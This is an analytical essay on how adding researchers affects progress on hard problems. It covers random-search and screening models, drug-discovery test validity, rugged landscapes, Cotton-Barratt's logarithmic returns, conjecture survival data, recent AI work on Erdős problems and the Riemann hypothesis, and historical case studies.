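Researchers rarely know how large the solution space is, partly because the number depends on what they count as a separate approach. A company looking for an antibiotic could count every compound it might test, which gives millions of approaches, or every family of similar compounds, which gives far fewer. Mathematicians often can't list the approaches at all, because the one that works may rely on a theorem nobody has proved yet, as happened with the Erdős discrepancy problem.

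### Searching with a perfect test

Suppose a problem has N possible approaches, of which k work. (N here counts approaches, not researchers as it did earlier.) Researchers try them in random order, never repeat one, and can always tell whether an approach has worked. The average number of trials they need, including the successful one, is

(N + 1)/(k + 1)

To see why, imagine all N approaches in the order the researchers would try them. The k successes split the N − k failures into k + 1 runs, which are equally long on average. The researchers have to try every approach in the first run, which takes (N − k)/(k + 1) trials on average, and then make one more trial, which is the first success.

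If one approach in 1,000 works, researchers need about 500 trials to find it. If four work, they need about 200 trials to find one, and if nine work, about 100. When only one works, ten researchers who each try one approach a year would take about 50 years to find it, and a hundred would take five or six. This is again the optimists' case, in which doubling the number of researchers halves the wait.

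The 50-year figure for ten researchers assumes that they share a list of what has failed. If each remembers only their own failures, ten researchers need about 91 years and a hundred need about ten. This kind of duplication at most doubles the search time, and a hundred researchers are still almost nine times as fast as ten. That corresponds to a λ of about 0.94 in Jones's equation, far above the 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues estimated for chess software. If duplicated work explains a λ that low, researchers must be concentrating on the same approaches.

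Suppose 90 of the hundred researchers stay with 50 fashionable approaches, none of which works. The other ten must try the remaining 950 approaches, which takes them about 48 years on average. The field then searches only as fast as it would with those ten researchers alone. Much of the work on the unit distance problem may have been like this.

Researchers can also save time by working out why an approach failed. Suppose there are 100 approaches, one of which works, and each comes in five variants that succeed or fail together. Researchers who know this will try one variant of each and need about 50 trials on average, compared with about 84 for those who treat the 500 variants as unrelated.

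### When the test makes mistakes

Trying an approach properly can take years, so researchers usually begin with a quick test and pursue only the approaches that pass. Suppose again that one approach in 1,000 works, and that the test detects it 80% of the time. If the test also passes 5% of the approaches that don't work, it will produce about 50 false positives per 1,000 approaches, and only about 1.6% of the approaches that pass will work. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, there will be about five false positives, and about 14% of the approaches that pass will work.

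The next table shows how much researcher time this requires if each test takes one researcher a week and each positive result takes two researcher-years to follow up.

| | 5% false positives | 0.5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Expected true positives | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected false positives | 50 | 5 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 1.6% | 14% |
| Researcher-years spent on testing | 20 | 20 |
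| Researcher-years spent on follow-up | 102 | 12 |
| Total researcher-years | 122 | 32 |

A field with the worse test would need nearly four times as many researchers to finish in the same time. Both fields would still have a 20% chance of rejecting the one approach that works. Adding people who trust the same test does not reduce that chance, as the decades after the 1954 study of stomach bacteria suggest.

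Repeating the test helps if its mistakes are due to chance. Requiring an approach to pass the 5% test twice would cut the false positives to two or three, and a positive result would be right about 20% of the time. The chance of detecting the working approach, however, would fall to 64%. If the test measures the wrong thing, repeating it gives the same wrong answer. In a simulation in *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, researchers who proposed theories at random from the whole space found the true one quickly, but their results were less reproducible than those of researchers who mostly compared false theories with each other and kept reproducing the same mistake.

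False positives can also mislead people who never ran the test. *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?* recounts how scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 prominent findings from laboratory cancer research and confirmed six. A team at Bayer could repeat only about a quarter of the studies it tried. If the original tests detected 80% of true ideas and wrongly passed 5% of false ones, a result as poor as Amgen's would require fewer than one in a hundred of the ideas tested to be true. That seems too pessimistic about cancer biology, so the real rate of false positives was probably well above 5%. Some of the failed findings had already led to many further papers that built on them without checking them. Adding researchers to such a field may just add more work built on mistakes.

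### Drug discovery

Drug companies use cheap tests on molecules, cells and animals to decide which candidates to take into clinical trials, and false positives in these tests are very expensive. According to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, only about 10% of candidates that enter clinical trials win approval, and failures account for about 75% of the cost of developing a drug.

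Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. That is a fall of nearly 100-fold. The pattern is known as Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with the name spelled backwards. (The fall that Bloom and colleagues found for new drugs was much smaller, but they measured effort differently and began in 1970.)

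Over the same period, the industry became far better at making and testing candidates. In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods raised the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold. Automated screening then cut the cost of testing a library of compounds about tenfold. If finding drugs depended only on the number of candidates tried, productivity should have risen sharply.

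Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, offer an explanation based on the quality of the tests. In their model, each candidate has a test score and a true value to patients, both of which follow a bell curve. The correlation between the two is the test's predictive validity. A test with a validity of 1 ranks candidates perfectly, and one with a validity of 0 ranks them no better than chance. A company pursues only the candidates that score above some threshold. Testing more candidates lets it raise the threshold and accept, say, only the top thousandth instead of the top hundredth.

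When good candidates are rare, small changes in a test's predictive validity matter a great deal. Over much of the range Scannell and Bosley examined, raising validity by 0.1 did more to improve the chance that a chosen candidate works than testing ten times as many candidates. They say such a change can sometimes offset a hundredfold difference in the number tested.

*Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, later gave an example in which one candidate in 1,000 is good and a company picks the one that scores best on a test out of 10,000. Raising the test's predictive validity from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the chance that the company's choice works from 5% to 10%. To do as well with the old test, the company would have to screen about 40 times as many candidates. If the test is very poor, even screening that many barely helps. With a predictive validity of 0.1,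 the same formula gives a chance of about 0.3% when the company screens 10,000 candidates and 0.4% when it screens 400,000.

One good test works better than several mediocre tests used one after another. When a tenth of candidates were good and each test passed its top tenth, Scannell and Bosley found that a single test with a validity of 0.9 required 14 candidates for each good one found. Two successive tests with a validity of 0.7 required 33, and three with a validity of 0.6 required 70. A second test can even make decisions worse if its results correlate strongly with those of the first but only weakly with outcomes in patients.

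### Did the tests get worse?

Scannell and Bosley suggest that the industry's tests became less predictive because the best ones fell out of use once they had produced good drugs. Good laboratory models of stomach acid, for example, led to safe and effective drugs, which left little reason to look for more. Researchers moved on to diseases for which they had only poor models, and because those models rarely produced a cure, people kept using them for decades. Scannell and Bosley also suspect that companies adopted fast molecular tests too eagerly, because managers can easily count the compounds a laboratory has screened but can only guess how well the screen predicts results in patients.

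The history of antibiotics fits this account. In the early 1930s, Gerhard Domagk tested probably no more than several hundred dyes and found Prontosil, the first sulfa drug. In the 1990s, companies had about ten million compounds in their combined libraries, which they tested against individual bacterial proteins. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 such screens of up to 500,000 compounds each and found nothing worth taking into trials as a broad-spectrum antibiotic. Across the industry, 34 companies ran more than 125 screens without finding a credible candidate.

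Domagk had tested his dyes on infected mice as well as on bacteria in culture. One early successful dye protected the mice but had no effect on the cultured bacteria, because it became active only after the body broke it down. Tests on cultured bacteria alone would have missed it.

The later failures may have had other causes. The modern libraries contained many compounds unlikely to make good antibiotics, and companies wanted drugs that worked against many kinds of bacteria, which are harder to find. Scannell and colleagues reply that Domagk's choice of chemicals was limited too, and that companies found many broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and 1960s with tests much like his. But the later companies had to find drugs that those earlier searches had missed. The comparison shows that a small search with a good test can succeed where a huge one with a poor test fails, but not how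 much of the difference was due to the test.

Cancer drugs are a better example because they worked best on cancers similar to those used to test them. For decades, researchers screened compounds on cancer cells that grew quickly in the laboratory. The drugs they found could cure some fast-growing cancers, such as childhood leukaemias, but did little for most patients with advanced disease.

Nobody has measured the predictive validity of the industry's tests over time, so the claim that it fell remains a hypothesis. Scannell and Bosley show that a small fall could have cancelled out large gains in efficiency. They criticise people who blame Eroom's law on a lack of easy discoveries, because those people often judge how easy discoveries were by how productive research was. Their own account risks the same circularity. It also resembles the explanation it is meant to replace, since treatments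 for diseases with good tests are a kind of easy discovery, as they partly acknowledge.

Predictive validity is still hard to measure. Companies give patients only the candidates that passed earlier tests, so they never find out which of the rejected ones would have worked. Scannell and colleagues also say that distinguishing confidently between correlations of 0.5 and 0.7 would take a sample of hundreds, although the difference could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug that enters trials. They recommend structured expert judgement instead, which is cheaper but may be wrong.

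More recent experience gives the hypothesis some support. Work on drugs that attack the hepatitis C virus directly was impractical until researchers found a way to make the virus's genetic material copy itself reliably in cultured cells. Companies could then screen compounds against it, and effective treatments followed. New drug approvals have also recovered since 2010, which Scannell and colleagues attribute partly to using genetics to better match drugs, laboratory models and patients. The recovery has been uneven. *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2022* reports between 48 and 59 approvals a year from 2018 to 2021, but *FDA Approvals of Biologics in 2022* reports only 22 in 2016 and 37 in 2022. These counts do not account for spending, so they do not show by themselves that research became more productive.

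If predictive validity matters this much, some of the people who screen candidates would achieve more by improving the tests. Companies have little reason to move them to that work. A firm can patent a new compound and keep the profits, but its rivals can often use what it learns about a better test. Using computers to screen faster doesn't solve the problem either. Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* discusses why an AI system trained on data from poor disease models would only produce wrong answers faster.

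### When the parts of a solution interact

So far each approach has been a separate item on a list. But a solution often has several parts, and researchers improve it by changing one part at a time. This works well if the parts are independent, but not if they interact.

Suppose a battery runs for five hours. Replacing only the electrode or only the electrolyte with a new type reduces this to three hours, but replacing both raises it to nine. An engineer who tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will stop at five hours. Researchers call such problems rugged landscapes, in which height represents the quality of a solution. The five-hour battery is on a low peak, and an engineer making one change at a time has to accept a worse battery before reaching the higher peak.

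The usual mathematical version is the NK model, which comes from the study of evolution. Each part of a solution has two possible settings, and how much a part contributes depends on its own setting and those of K others. If K is 0, there is a single peak, and anyone who keeps improving one part at a time will reach it. *Rigorous Results for the NK Model* (Durrett and Limic, 2003) describes landscapes with K of 1 or more as complicated, with many local peaks. A solution with 20 parts has about a million possible versions, each with 20 neighbours that differ in one part. In the extreme case, where every part depends on all the others, a given version has a 1 in 21 chance of being better than all its neighbours. There are therefore about 50,000 peaks, and most of them fall well short of the best solution.

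On such a landscape, where researchers start matters more than how many there are. Suppose a random starting point has a 5% chance of leading to a good enough peak. If fifty researchers start from different random points, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them will reach such a peak. If all fifty start from the same random point and follow the same steps, the chance is still 5%, and hiring another fifty who do the same won't change it.

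Sharing results can reduce this variety. In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated 100 searchers on a rugged landscape. In each round, searchers copied the best solution among their network neighbours if it beat their own. Otherwise they tried a small change and kept it if it helped. When everyone was connected to everyone else, the group improved quickly but soon settled on one peak and stopped improving. When each searcher had only a couple of neighbours, good solutions spread slowly, which gave people time to find better ones, and the group did better in the end. Zollman's sparse networks helped instead by limiting the damage from unlucky results.

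The harm comes partly from Lazer and Friedman's searchers copying the best solution they can see. In Jingyi Wu's later version of the model, searchers did better when they copied a solution better than their own, but not necessarily the best, because they did not all end up with the same one. Copying this way preserved variety only if they didn't do it too often.

Real people may also be less likely to get stuck. *Search on Rugged Landscapes* reports a laboratory experiment in which people made small changes after a success and tried increasingly different solutions after failures. They tended to explore too much, leaving a promising area before they had finished improving their solution. A group of such people might benefit from seeing each other's best solutions. Lazer and Friedman's result is therefore only a weak reason to limit communication in general.

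### Theory

The main objection to all these models is that researchers do not search at random. Domagk chose dyes partly because earlier scientists had noticed that some dyes stain microbes but not the surrounding tissue. A good theory can rule out most of the solution space before anyone runs a test.

If a theory correctly eliminates 990 of 1,000 approaches, the average number of trials falls from about 500 to 5.5. Without the theory, a field would need about 90 times as many researchers to save as much time. The theory also makes test results more reliable, because only nine wrong approaches are left to produce false positives. A positive result from the test with a 5% false positive rate is now right 64% of the time, up from 1.6%.

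Actual theories usually achieve less. Scannell and colleagues report that drug projects are roughly twice as likely to succeed when human genetic evidence links the drug's target to the disease, which is valuable but far less powerful than eliminating 99% of the candidates. Evidence from conditions caused by a single gene is a much better guide than the weak statistical associations found by scanning the genomes of large populations.

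A theory can also rule out the approach that works, much as belief in the unit distance conjecture may have discouraged mathematicians from looking for a counterexample. A few researchers can guard against this by searching where the theory predicts there is nothing to find, although most of them will fail if the theory is right.

In a field with no good theory, research is closer to random search, so extra people should help more. But such a field often lacks a good test too, because researchers need some understanding of a problem to know what to measure. The extra people may then produce many promising results without being able to tell which are right.

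## Problems of unknown difficulty: what earlier failure shows

Researchers who lack a good theory of a problem may have no idea how large its solution space is, but they usually know roughly how much effort has already failed. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out what that failure implies about further effort. He gives a precise version of the claim, often made about AI alignment, that neglected problems are worth working on.

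### Logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty, D, and that researchers solve it when their total effort reaches D, with no results before then. Planners can estimate D fairly well for some jobs, such as giving every child a laptop, but may not know even its order of magnitude for others, such as building an economical fusion reactor. He roughly defines this second kind of problem as one where no tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years, seems more than 30% likely to contain D.

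Someone who knows this little has little reason to favour one order of magnitude over another. Cotton-Barratt therefore treats D as equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude between a lowest plausible value, a, and a highest, b. If a is 3 researcher-years and b is 3 million, each of the six orders of magnitude between them has a one in six chance of containing D. Before anyone starts work, a solution is as likely to come between 3 and 30 researcher-years as between 300,000 and 3 million. He calls this logarithmic returns, because the chance of success grows with the logarithm of total effort.

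Now suppose researchers have spent x researcher-years without success. D must lie between x and b, a range whose length on a logarithmic scale is ln(b/x). Raising total effort from x to y covers ln(y/x) of that range, so the chance of a solution is

ln(y/x) / ln(b/x)

The lowest plausible value, a, no longer matters. The next table applies the formula to two invented problems, with b set to 3 million researcher-years, which equals 30,000 people working for a century.

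| Researcher-years already spent | Researcher-years added | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 10% |
| 300,000 | 3,000 | 0.4% |
| 300,000 | 78,000 | 10% |
| 300,000 | 300,000 | 30% |

The same 3,000 researcher-years are about 23 times as likely to solve the neglected problem as the well-studied one. This is not because the neglected problem is easier. Doubling the effort on the well-studied problem would give a 30% chance of solving it, compared with 10% for 3,000 researcher-years on the neglected one, but it would take a hundred times as many researcher-years.

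### Solvability and the upper limit

The formula assumes that b researcher-years will certainly be enough. Suppose instead that each problem initially had a 50% chance of being unsolvable. A solvable problem would have had a 50% chance of being solved within the first 3,000 researcher-years, which is halfway through the six orders of magnitude, while an unsolvable one would certainly still be open. The odds that the neglected problem is unsolvable have therefore risen from even to two to one, and the chance of solving it with another 3,000 researcher-years falls from 10% to 3.3%.

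The well-studied problem has remained unsolved through five of the six orders of magnitude, so the odds that it is unsolvable are six to one. Its chance of being solved therefore falls from 0.4% to 0.06%. Doubt about solvability makes both problems less attractive, but it makes the neglected one better by comparison.

The upper limit, b, is a guess, but the estimates change much less than it does. Raising b a thousandfold, to 3 billion researcher-years, lowers the chance for the neglected problem from 10% to 5% and for the well-studied one from 0.4% to 0.1%. With the limit at 3 million, the formula gives each additional researcher-year past about 1.1 million a better chance than the last. This happens only because the formula assumes success by 3 million, which is too confident after a million researcher-years of failure.

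Cotton-Barratt also considers a version with no upper limit, based on the Pareto distribution. After x researcher-years of failure, the next one solves the problem with probability α/x, where α is a constant that has to be estimated from experience with other problems. If α is 0.15, another 3,000 researcher-years give about a 10% chance of solving the neglected problem and a 0.15% chance of solving the well-studied one. The neglected problem's advantage depends much less on α than the 10% figure does.

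Cotton-Barratt's formula is for people who know very little about how hard a problem is, and anyone who knows more should use what they know. For example, the formula does not hold if people know that a solution requires some minimum amount of work. A new vaccine needs large clinical trials however easy the science turns out to be, so doubling a budget of $2 million would achieve almost nothing.

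### Is all effort comparable?

The formula counts a researcher-year in 1950 the same as one today, although today's researcher has better tools and more theorems to use. Cotton-Barratt thinks allowing for such differences would not change the estimates much. That seems too optimistic, because effort can also go in the wrong direction.

Suppose that 99% of the 300,000 researcher-years spent on the well-studied problem went into trying to prove a false conjecture, and only 3,000 went into looking for a counterexample. Another 3,000 spent on a proof would have no chance of success, but if they were spent on finding a counterexample, x would really be 3,000 and the chance would be closer to 10% than to 0.4%. A famous problem can be neglected in this sense, as the unit distance problem probably was.

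The opposite mistake is to count only the people who explicitly worked on a problem. Thousands of others may have studied related questions and would probably have noticed an easy solution, in which case x is larger than that count suggests.

The formula also gives the same 10% whether 3,000 people work for one year or 100 people work for thirty, although the larger group would duplicate more of each other's work and have no time for a long series of steps that must be done in order.

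### When neglect is a judgement

A problem may also have few researchers because the people who understand it think it is hopeless. An expert who gives up after an afternoon adds almost nothing to x, so the formula does not account for their opinion.

How much this matters depends on how well experts can tell which problems are hopeless. Suppose half of all problems are hopeless, and experts abandon 90% of the hopeless ones and 30% of the others after a first look. Three quarters of the abandoned problems are then hopeless, compared with one in eight of those they keep. This reduces the neglected problem's advantage from 23-fold to about 7-fold. If experts abandoned 99% of the hopeless problems and only 5% of the others, the advantage would almost vanish.

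People also neglect problems for reasons that don't suggest the problems are hopeless. According to Spektrum's *KI als Inspiration*, experts have not tried many of the Erdős problems because the claims in them do not have far-reaching consequences. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, told The Indian Express (*AI solved an 80-year maths problem. Here’s why this matters beyond mathematics*) that mathematicians tend to have depth rather than breadth, so they can all miss a powerful technique from another field.

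A funder can ask experts why they avoid a problem. Their neglect is evidence that the problem is hard if they describe an obstacle that defeats every approach they know, but not if they have never thought about it.

### How long conjectures stay open

The history of mathematics is long enough that we can check these ideas against data, at least roughly. In 2014 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians had proposed and resolved each one, and it updated the list in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the share still open after a given number of years closely follows an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years.

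The estimate uses the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. The method includes conjectures that are still open, counting each for the time it has been open so far. Leaving them out would make conjectures seem to be resolved much faster than they are.

A half-life of 117 years means that mathematicians resolve about 0.6% of open conjectures each year, however old the conjectures are. A conjecture that has been open for a century and one proposed yesterday both have about a 6% chance of being resolved in the next decade, so years of failure don't help predict how much longer a conjecture will stay open.

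This looks inconsistent with Cotton-Barratt's argument, in which the chance from another researcher-year falls as failures accumulate. But the number of mathematicians has grown. In the Pareto version, an extra researcher-year has a chance of α/x. If total effort x grows by a constant fraction g each year, researchers add about gx researcher-years annually, and the yearly chance is

(α/x) × gx = αg

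The x cancels, leaving a constant yearly rate. If total effort grew by 3% a year, for example, α would have to be about 0.2 to match the Wikipedia data. Total effort would double every 23 years, and each doubling would resolve about 13% of the conjectures still open.

The optimists' formula, in which each researcher-year has the same independent chance p of solving the problem, fits less well. If it were right, a growing profession would have resolved conjectures at a rising yearly rate. The worse fit is slight evidence for logarithmic returns, but only if effort on each conjecture grew along with the profession. Mathematicians may instead have worked hard on a new conjecture for a few years and then mostly left it alone.

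The sample is also biased in ways that Bergal acknowledges. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually solved it, which makes conjectures look easier than they are. But a conjecture can also become famous by remaining unsolved, as Fermat's Last Theorem did for more than 350 years, and that makes conjectures look harder than they are. Few of the conjectures are old enough to provide much evidence about the later part of the curve. The data also end before AI systems began solving open problems.

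### Multiplying the effort with AI

Nobody records how many researcher-years go into each mathematical problem, and mathematicians rarely publish their failures. AI attempts make a better experiment because their cost is known and anyone with enough money can repeat them. AI companies seldom report their failures either, but Adamczewski and Bloom reported theirs for their 68 Erdős problems. The best of their five models, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two within the $300 limit. Adamczewski and Bloom then reran it with larger budgets and different settings. By the time it had solved five, the total cost had passed $220,000, about eleven times the cost of its first run.

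| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

If every attempt on these problems had the same chance of success, about 7%, six successes in six attempts at one problem would be almost impossible. The problems must therefore differ greatly in difficulty for this model, as Cotton-Barratt's argument assumes. But D is not a sharp threshold, since one solution to problem 1 cost more than three times as much as the other.

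In a later post, Cotton-Barratt extends his reasoning from a single problem to a field with many. If their difficulties are spread evenly across orders of magnitude, each doubling of effort should solve about the same number of problems. An elevenfold increase, or about three and a half doublings, brought three more solutions, roughly one per doubling. This is compatible with logarithmic returns, but five solutions are too few to rule out other patterns. Much of the extra money also went on repeating similar attempts rather than on one long attempt.

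The failures are weaker evidence of difficulty than they look. The model had to write its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and even a correct idea can be very laborious to write in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the unit distance problem as an example. The AI's proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical English but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result the proof relied on.

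Newer results suggest that the failures mostly showed the limits of one model. Epoch AI lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, 2026, whether by people or AI. Many of the solutions came from an October 6 release, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal model. At least five of the 12 newly solved problems must have been among the 56 that Astra had repeatedly failed to solve, because only seven other unsolved problems were left.

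The newer model did not obviously need a larger budget. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result in the release cost between $100 and $1,000. If that is right, changing the model achieved more in a few weeks than 172 further attempts with the old one. This seriously weakens the assumption that all effort is comparable. Failed attempts by one kind of researcher, human or artificial, may be weak evidence of what a different kind could do at the same cost.

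The new model still failed on most of the problems it tried. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 and published results on 372. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems posed. The true rate could be higher, because International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company published only the results it judged significant. It could be lower, because OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

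### Hard problems or ignored ones?

At first, AI mostly solved problems that people had ignored. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. Only 1% to 2% of the attempts had succeeded, mostly on the easier problems. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Terence Tao said the models were good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones, tedious work that people don't want to do. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who worked with Tao on an AI project, said an expert might have obtained any one of its results within a few months.

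Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus did better on obscure problems too. It proved 44 of 492 conjectures (about 9%) from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, but only 9 of 353 (2.5%) from the Erdős collection, according to the Russian news report *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026). This would fit with neglected problems being easier to solve, but conjectures about number sequences may also be simpler in themselves.

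The unit distance problem doesn't fit this explanation. Bloom told The Indian Express that he had ranked it among his ten favourite Erdős problems and thought a solution was a long way off. Like most people, he expected a proof, not a counterexample. He and his colleagues then used the AI's method to find a counterexample to a version of another old Erdős conjecture, the sum-product problem. Spektrum reports that he was surprised by how simple it was. Mathematicians had tried for decades to solve both problems, and much of the difficulty turned out to be thinking of a method from another branch of mathematics.

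The October release contains more famous problems. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. OpenAI therefore published results for 18% of those 500, about twice the share for all the problems posed. This does not show that famous problems were easier, because a company that publishes only significant results will mostly leave out obscure problems. But a scarcity of earlier attempts cannot explain all of these results.

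The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most studied problem of all, had been unproved since 1859. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's AI model Claude, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct, after several independent programs had checked them. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

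Few people had expected this. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Based on the survival curve for conjectures, the hypothesis had about a 0.6% chance of being resolved in 2026. One unlikely event does not refute the curve, but its rate describes what mathematicians achieved with the methods they had before 2020, and it was a poor guide once those methods changed.

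AI may not have been necessary. Understanding AI also describes a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and shared with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They are still checking it. If it is correct, a person could have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI, despite 167 years of failure.

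## Six problems compared

People who argue about how many researchers a problem needs usually have a few famous examples in mind, and each side can find examples that support its view. In debates about AI alignment, those who want a larger field say that it takes thousands of scientists to produce one important breakthrough, while their opponents say that twenty good people often achieve more than a workforce of thousands.

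The table below compares six efforts on five features. Four of them succeeded, and two are still going on.

| Problem | People engaged | Knowledge at the start | Solution space | Cost and speed of checking | Scope for dividing the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, 1986–1994 | One, later two; no reliable count of earlier contributors | A proven link to a well-studied conjecture | Unknown | Cheap, but months of experts' time | Little |
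| Manhattan Project, 1942–1945 | 125,310 at the peak, with a small group on theory | The basic physics of fission | A few routes | Quick for parts; one full test, in 1945 | Large, especially in construction |
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | Staff of 20 centres; no reliable count | A method that worked but cost too much | Very small | Cheap and fast | Nearly all of it |
| Controlled fusion, 1950s to now | 5,606 in private companies in 2026; no reliable count elsewhere | The fusion reaction, but not how to contain it | A few types of machine, each with many designs | Years or decades, and up to billions of dollars | Large within one machine, little between successive ones |
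| Alzheimer's disease, 1980s to now | No reliable count | Two suspect proteins, later some rare mutations | Large and unknown | Expensive trials of 18 months or more | Large between drugs, little within a trial |
| Protein-structure prediction, 1994–2020 | 34 authors on the decisive paper; no reliable count of earlier contributors | A protein's sequence largely determines its shape | Large | Cheap, fast and accurate | Large for collecting data, less for designing the program |

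The numbers of people are not comparable across problems. The Manhattan Project figure is mostly construction and plant workers, the fusion figure leaves out all public laboratories, and the protein prediction figure comes from the author list of a single paper.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, after working on it for about seven years, mostly alone and in secret. By September, mathematicians checking the proof had found an error. Wiles needed another year to correct it, with help from his former student Richard Taylor. The problem took more than 350 years to solve if we count from Fermat's claim, or about eight if we count from when Wiles began working on it.

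Wiles could start in 1986 because others had just linked Fermat's Last Theorem to a conjecture about elliptic curves, which are a kind of curve with a cubic equation. The conjecture, which Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura began to develop in the 1950s, is that every elliptic curve is modular, meaning that it corresponds to a highly symmetric function of a certain type. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey suggested that a counterexample to Fermat would produce an elliptic curve that was not modular. Jean-Pierre Serre identified the step missing from Frey's argument, and Ken Ribet proved it in 1986. This meant that a proof of the conjecture for a large enough class of elliptic curves would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and Wiles found such a proof.

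That earlier work best explains the timing. No number of mathematicians in 1886 could have taken Wiles's route, because neither the conjecture nor most of the tools existed. The alternative explanation is that Wiles was exceptional. Ribet's result was available to everyone, but nearly all experts thought existing methods could not prove the conjecture, and few made a serious attempt. They were wrong, so their neglect was poor evidence of how hard the problem was. If a hundred more number theorists had ignored their colleagues' pessimism, one of them might have proved it sooner, but a team of a hundred working on Wiles's own approach would probably have had little to do.

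Once the method worked, others quickly extended it. By 2001 Taylor and three other mathematicians, two of them also former students of Wiles, had proved the conjecture for all elliptic curves with rational coefficients.

### The Manhattan Project

In late 1942 the American atomic bomb existed mostly on paper. Less than two years later the project had 125,310 employees, according to *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Turnover was high, about 20% a month among construction workers at one site, so the total number hired was far larger. Wellerstein estimates that it took about half a million people to build the bombs by August 1945.

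Few of the Manhattan Project's workers were researchers. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, and its related sites employed a couple of thousand people at most, or less than 2% of the project's peak workforce. A small group of them worked on theory under the physicist Hans Bethe. The Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* points out that the vast majority of the project's workers did not know what the project was for. They could hardly have contributed ideas about how to achieve it. They built and ran the plants that made the uranium and plutonium needed for the bombs.

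The Manhattan Project moved quickly mainly because physicists already understood fission well enough to tell engineers what to build. There were only a few plausible routes to a bomb, and the project could afford to try several at once. It built large plants for three methods of enriching uranium, and reactors for making plutonium, before anyone knew which would work best. When physicists discovered in 1944 that one bomb design would not work with plutonium from these reactors, Los Alamos moved much of its staff to another design and tested it successfully in July 1945.

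The obvious competing explanation is wartime spending, which totaled about $2 billion. Knowledge of fission alone was clearly not enough, because German physicists also had it and did not build a bomb. Their government never paid for an industrial effort on this scale.

The Soviet project suggests that most of the labour went into producing material such as enriched uranium, rather than finding out how to build a bomb. Soviet spies had obtained the American design, which should have greatly reduced the number of people needed if finding out how had been most of the work. Yet Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet project used about 600,000 people, about as many as the American one.

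### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the three billion letters of human DNA. The NIH's *Human Genome Project* explains that James Watson and Francis Crick had described the structure of DNA in 1953, and that methods for reading its letters had existed since the mid-1970s. The project therefore started with a working method and only had to make it cheap enough to read all three billion letters.

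Few scientific problems have been easier to divide than sequencing the human genome. The Genomics Education Programme's *Human Genome Project* describes how researchers cut the genome into fragments, copied them inside bacteria and worked out how they overlapped. Each centre could then read its own fragments without waiting for the others. The overlaps also served as a check, since two fragments that shared a stretch of DNA should give the same letters for that stretch. *The Big Picture*, from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), reports that 20 universities and research centres in six countries took part, at a cost of roughly $3 billion, but it doesn't give the number of researchers.

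However, dividing the work doesn't explain why most of the results came so late. Eight years after the launch, the centres had finished less than a tenth of the sequence. By late 2002 they could read more than 1.4 billion letters a year at less than 9 cents each, enough to read the whole genome once in about two years. Most of this improvement came from better machines and procedures. The NHGRI's *Human Genome Project FAQ* says the project automated whatever it could and concentrated the research in major centres for economies of scale. Hiring several times as many technicians in 1990 would have produced the sequence sooner, but at an enormous price.

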